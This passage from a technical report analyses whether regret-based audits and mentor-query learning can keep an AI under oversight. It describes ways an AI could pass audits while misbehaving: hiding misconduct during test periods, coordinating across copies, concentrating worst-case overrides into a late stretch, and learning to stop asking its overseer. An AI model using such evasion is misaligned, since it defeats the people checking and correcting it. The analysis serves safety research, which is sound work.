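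The audit also detects information only if it affects the AI's choice of action. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. Similarly, an AI that can recognise dangerous tasks but treats them like any others may have no ordinary swap regret. To detect this failure, the auditor would need to label the dangerous tasks herself.

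An audit can miss coordination if its threshold is based on ordinary systems' regret. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes sellers who coordinate their bids while each seller's own bids still look competitive. Noise gives honest sellers some regret, and coordinating adds none, so a threshold high enough to pass the honest sellers also passes the coordinating ones. Auditing several AIs one at a time could miss coordination between them for the same reason.

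An AI may also behave differently during tests. Hartline and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that software can hide misconduct from tests, which is one reason they use data from deployment. Deployment data help less if the AI can tell which periods the auditor will examine, so the auditor should log every round, or choose the periods at random and keep the choice secret.

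Even a complete and accurate record covers only one run. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller who secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to use a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. The seller passes the audit if the coin selects the competitive algorithm. They prove that no test of the record could reliably estimate the regret of the whole procedure, including the coin toss. An auditor with records from many copies of an AI can do better, because each copy is like another coin toss. But if one copy in 10,000 systematically overrides at a loss, a random sample of 1,000 records has only about a 10% chance of including it.

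## From the average to the worst round

Training guarantees and audits both limit average swap regret, but the average can be low even when some rounds are very bad. With three actions and a million rounds, the rate formula from the section on training allows total swap regret of about 3,600 times h, where h is the gap between the highest and lowest payoff in a single round. One choice can lower the AI's payoff by at most h, so the guarantee allows about 3,600 rounds in which the AI makes the worst possible choice.

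### The allowance of bad rounds

The allowance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the number of bad rounds can keep rising even as their share of all rounds shrinks.

| Rounds played | Worst-case rounds allowed | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 363 | 3.6% |
| 1 million | 3,631 | 0.36% |
| 100 million | 36,309 | 0.036% |

The bound doesn't limit when the bad rounds occur. At 100 rounds per working day, an AI could play without error for almost 40 years and then make the worst choice in every round for 36 days.

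The number can also be higher than the table shows, because gains from some overrides offset losses from others. Suppose the AI overrides in 100,000 harmless rounds and gains 0.1h in each. Complying instead would give up those 10,000h, so the AI could also make about 13,600 of the worst overrides before its regret reached the limit.

Failures can be serious even when their rate is low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test. Most went as intended, but in 10 of them an AI agent took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

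Including disasters in the payoffs would not solve the problem. Suppose ordinary payoffs run from 0 to 1, and developers set the payoff of a disaster at about minus a million. This raises h to a million and the limit on total regret to 3.6 billion points. Each disaster uses up a million points, so the limit still allows about 3,600 disasters. The recommended learning rate also falls in proportion as h rises, so the AI reacts to a disaster no faster than it used to react to losing a single point. The limit also no longer restricts ordinary errors, since a million errors of 1 point each would use up only a small part of it.

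A better algorithm can reduce the allowance but not remove it. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* presents a method whose total swap regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided that every player uses it. Against an arbitrary opponent, the guaranteed limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate. An overseer is unlikely to use the AI's learning method, so the logarithmic limit probably doesn't apply. Even if it did, the limit would keep rising, since the natural logarithm is about 14 at a million rounds and 21 at a billion.

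Overrides that benefit the AI use up none of the allowance, however much they cost the overseer.

An AI with low average swap regret can also have a strong incentive to override. If its average swap regret is 0.0036 and it defers in 1% of rounds, the earlier bound for rare categories allows it to gain as much as 0.36 per deferral by overriding.

### Average play, most rounds and the last round

An AI's behaviour can converge in several senses, some much weaker than others. Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024) distinguish three in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*. To illustrate them, suppose the overseer's behaviour is fixed and the AI's target is to override with probability 0.1.

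- **Time-averaged convergence** means that play approaches the target when averaged over all rounds. An AI that always overrides in every tenth round and never in between satisfies this.
- **Frequent-iterate convergence** means that play is close to the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. An AI satisfies this if it overrides with probability 0.1, except in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it is certain to override.
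- **Last-iterate convergence** means that play in the current round approaches the target and stays close to it. The AI's probability of overriding must settle at 0.1, without exceptional rounds later.

When both sides have low swap regret, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In general, this doesn't imply either of the stronger kinds of convergence.

The average is more informative if the target is never to override. If the AI's average probability of overriding is 0.001, its probability can exceed 0.1 in at most 1% of rounds, because more such rounds would push the average above 0.001. Time-averaged convergence to zero therefore implies frequent-iterate convergence. With a target such as 0.1 or 0.5, rounds above the target can offset rounds below it.

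Paes Leme and colleagues prove that low swap regret leads to frequent-iterate convergence in almost all symmetric zero-sum games, if both players use the same algorithm and start from the same point. A game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and exchanging their roles exchanges their payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors. The proof also assumes that each player sees the other's probabilities, or at least what each of their own actions would have earned.

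A simplified version of the argument uses the variance of the players' probabilities:

1. The players start alike and receive the same information, so they use the same probabilities in every round. Let p_t be the probability that each plays rock in round t.
2. The expected share of rounds in which both play rock is the average of p_t².
3. Low swap regret brings average play close to a correlated equilibrium. Almost every symmetric zero-sum game has only one, in which the players choose independently.
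4. The average of p_t² must therefore approach the square of the average of p_t.
5. The difference between these two numbers is the variance of p_t. It goes to zero, so p_t is close to its average in almost all rounds.

In simulations of rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds, when both players used exponential weights, which has low external regret, their probabilities circled the equilibrium without reaching it. Each of the three matching pairs, such as rock against rock, had a share of 0.120, compared with 0.111 for independent play. The extra 0.009 is the variance in the probability of rock, which typically differed from one third by about 0.09. With Blum and Mansour's algorithm, which has low swap regret, all nine pairs had a share of 0.111 and the probabilities converged.

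Even this theorem leaves some rounds unrestricted. Both players could act arbitrarily in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and leave those rounds out of their learning. A million rounds include only 1,000 of these, so swap regret would stay low. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that low swap regret alone therefore cannot be used to prove last-iterate convergence.

The theorem also fails for asymmetric zero-sum games. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Supervision has the same structure if the AI wins a point from the overseer when it overrides while she isn't watching or complies while she is, and loses a point to her otherwise. In equilibrium, the AI overrides half the time and she watches half the time.

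Each side has only two actions, so an algorithm with low external regret also has low swap regret. Exponential weights has low external regret, but earlier research found that it behaves chaotically in matching pennies. Unless play starts exactly at the equilibrium, it moves away from it and towards strategies in which each player is almost certain to choose one action. An AI that overrides half the time on average might therefore override almost every time in some periods and hardly ever in others.

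Paes Leme and colleagues show that different starting points are enough to prevent convergence even in rock-paper-scissors when both players use Blum and Mansour's algorithm. An AI and its overseer usually differ in their actions, payoffs and ways of learning, so the positive result doesn't cover them. That result is more relevant to two copies of the same system that train against each other.

### When one error is final

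Sublinear regret is a reasonable goal if an AI can make up for its errors later. When a single error can be irreversible, researchers need to either keep dangerous actions out of live use or require a stronger guarantee.

An older model takes the first approach in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and can learn only about the one it chose. In each round, the learner either tests its chosen action or uses it live. It observes the action's reward and risk of catastrophe only when testing. Live use adds the reward minus risk/τ to the learner's payoff, where the tolerance τ may be extremely small, and tests add nothing.

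The learner tests riskier actions more often, and always tests an action whose risk exceeds a set multiple of τ. This limits how much a live action can lose, so a tiny τ doesn't increase the regret bound. Regret and the number of tests both grow no faster than the number of rounds to the power 5/6, for any τ.

The bound also limits the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, τ is one in a trillion, and regret over a million rounds is at most a million points. The model assumes one action is always risk-free, so the learner's total payoff can't be lower than minus a million. Its total reward is at most a million, so the risks it takes in live use add up to at most two in a million. However, the learner needs an estimate of each action's risk before testing it, and the estimates must be high enough to be safe but not so high that the learner tests almost everything. The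 guarantee also holds only if the learner's payoff includes the risk.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take the second approach. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, from a serious medical error to a large-scale disaster. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, so small risks matter if there are enough of them. The table assumes the same risk in every round.

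| Risk of catastrophe in each round | Chance of avoiding it for a million rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

In each round, the AI either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoffs measure safety rather than what the AI might want. The AI never observes them, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the AI's. It compares the AI with the mentor, whereas swap regret compares the AI's results with those it would have got by consistently replacing some of its actions with others.

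Plaut and colleagues require subconstant regret, which means that the total regret, not just the average, goes to zero as the planned length of the run increases. The total can't fall during a run if each error adds to it, but developers choose the length in advance, and a longer run uses more cautious settings.

### Why access to a mentor is not enough

The paper's first theorem is that worst-case regret grows without limit if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The chance of avoiding catastrophe can then go to zero, even when the mentor never makes a mistake.

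In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the AI has two actions. Plaut and colleagues divide this range into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

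Suppose the AI asks 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds. The proof then uses a million sections, and the AI asks no questions in at least 99% of them. It can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong about 50 million times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of about one in four million. Over all the wrong guesses, the AI has only about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

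The construction requires a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. For a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is sufficient:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This means that there is a fixed limit on how many mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing the situations one at a time.
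- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations that policies in the class can sort into two groups in every possible way.

For example, suppose the mentor approves every proposal with a risk score below some cut-off, and the AI has to learn the cut-off. The VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off can approve the riskier of two proposals and reject the safer one. But the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always choose a score between the highest one known to be approved and the lowest one known to be rejected, and force another mistake. If the scores are spread out instead, few of them fall into the shrinking gap, and the AI can learn the rule.

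### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The AI must also be able to transfer what it learns from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Suppose the mentor chose an action in situation x′ and the AI uses it in situation x. The chance of avoiding catastrophe may then differ from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most

L × the distance between x and x′

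where L is a constant. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. If doctors can safely disregard one that measures 3 mm, they can probably disregard a similar one of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to treat the two spots as far apart.

The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to find the nearest relevant situation in its memory. Each round has four steps:

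1. The AI selects a policy with Hedge, a version of exponential weights that gives weights to whole policies instead of single actions.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
3. It looks up the nearest remembered situation in which the mentor took the action that the selected policy recommends. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it.
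4. If it has not asked, it takes the recommended action.

Hedge limits how often the AI chooses a different action from the mentor, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how much risk each such mistake can add. Suppose there are two actions and a million rounds, and one number describes each situation. With the recommended settings, the AI asks the mentor at random in 10% of rounds, and also whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 0.0001, for a total of about 0.01.

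Both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as the planned run gets longer, but very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. The next table leaves out logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Increase in rounds to cut the regret bound to a tenth | Increase in rounds to halve the bound on the share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 64 times |
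| 3 | 10 million times | About 16,000 times |
| 10 | 10²¹ times | About 4 trillion times |

Descriptions of real tasks may need far more than ten numbers, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't give a practical number of questions. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because it keeps a weight for every policy in a large list. For a class with a VC dimension of 5, the paper's construction allows a list of about 10²⁸ policies at the settings used above. Plaut and colleagues hope that faster methods from ordinary online learning can be adapted.

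In practice, recognising unfamiliar situations may be the hardest part. Researchers have many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but nobody has established whether these methods measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that without the local generalization assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

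How much safety the guarantee provides depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor's choices carry a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round, catastrophe is almost certain over a million rounds, even though an AI that copied those choices perfectly would have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for an application is almost always safe, people should perhaps not use AI for it.

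### When actions change what comes later

The 2025 paper compares the AI and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. That comparison can miss the harm done by an action that changes which situations arise later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the AI can't tell which is which.

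After a wrong choice, all actions within each later round earn the same, so comparing them shows no regret. The same is true in the earlier example, where the AI's first action can lead to a permanent shutdown.

The 2026 paper instead compares the total rewards the AI and the mentor would earn from the same starting state, even if they later reach different states. It proves that with a mentor, local generalization and a learnable policy class, average regret and the share of rounds in which the AI asks a question can both go to zero. This holds even with infinitely many possible states and without anyone resetting the AI after an error.

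To prove the result, Plaut and colleagues start with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives feedback in every round and adapt it to learn only when it asks. They then add the rule about unfamiliar situations to obtain an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they show that the same algorithm also earns high reward. This works because the AI never observes the payoffs that represent safety, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The safety bound therefore holds for all suitable payoff functions at once, and they can choose ones that represent the probabilities of moving between states.

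The guarantee on reward is sublinear, so it restricts early disasters more than late ones. Suppose the mentor earns 1 point in every round and a disaster reduces all later rewards to 0. If average regret is at most 0.01, the chance of a disaster in the first round is at most 1%. But a disaster in the last 10,000 of a million rounds loses at most 10,000 points, an average of 0.01 per round, so the same limit allows a late disaster even with probability 1. Protection against late disasters has to come from the subconstant bound on catastrophe.

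The AI's reward may also stay below the best possible, since the theorem guarantees only that it will nearly match the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues discuss earlier work by Kosoy, in which an AI can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment.

### An AI that prefers not to ask

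These results about asking apply to an algorithm that asks because its designers built it to. It doesn't weigh asking against its own interests, so the theorems don't cover an AI that would rather act alone. The mentor also never intervenes without being asked, so the results concern whether the AI waits for a correction, not whether it accepts one it didn't request.

Reducing swap regret can even discourage the AI from asking questions. In the example with a million rounds, the AI asked a question in roughly 100,000 rounds chosen at random. Suppose each question lowers its payoff by 0.01 and its payoff leaves out the risk to people. The AI would then have scored about 1,000 points more by acting alone in those rounds, so training it to reduce swap regret would teach it to stop asking. These questions help mainly by teaching the AI something it can use in later rounds, and swap regret doesn't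 count that benefit.

A developer could have a separate program, instead of the AI, decide which proposed actions to send to the overseer. The program would send her any action for which it found no similar case where she had chosen the same action. Local generalization would still limit the extra risk of every action that passed this check, but the theorem's guarantee of few mistakes also depends on an AI that tries to match the mentor.

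With the same settings as before, an AI that didn't try to match the overseer could add a risk of up to 0.0001 each time it chose an action she would have rejected but had approved in a very similar case. If situations kept falling near the boundary between what she approves and rejects, it could do this in nearly all of the million rounds. The risks would add up to about 100, making catastrophe almost certain even though every action had passed the check.
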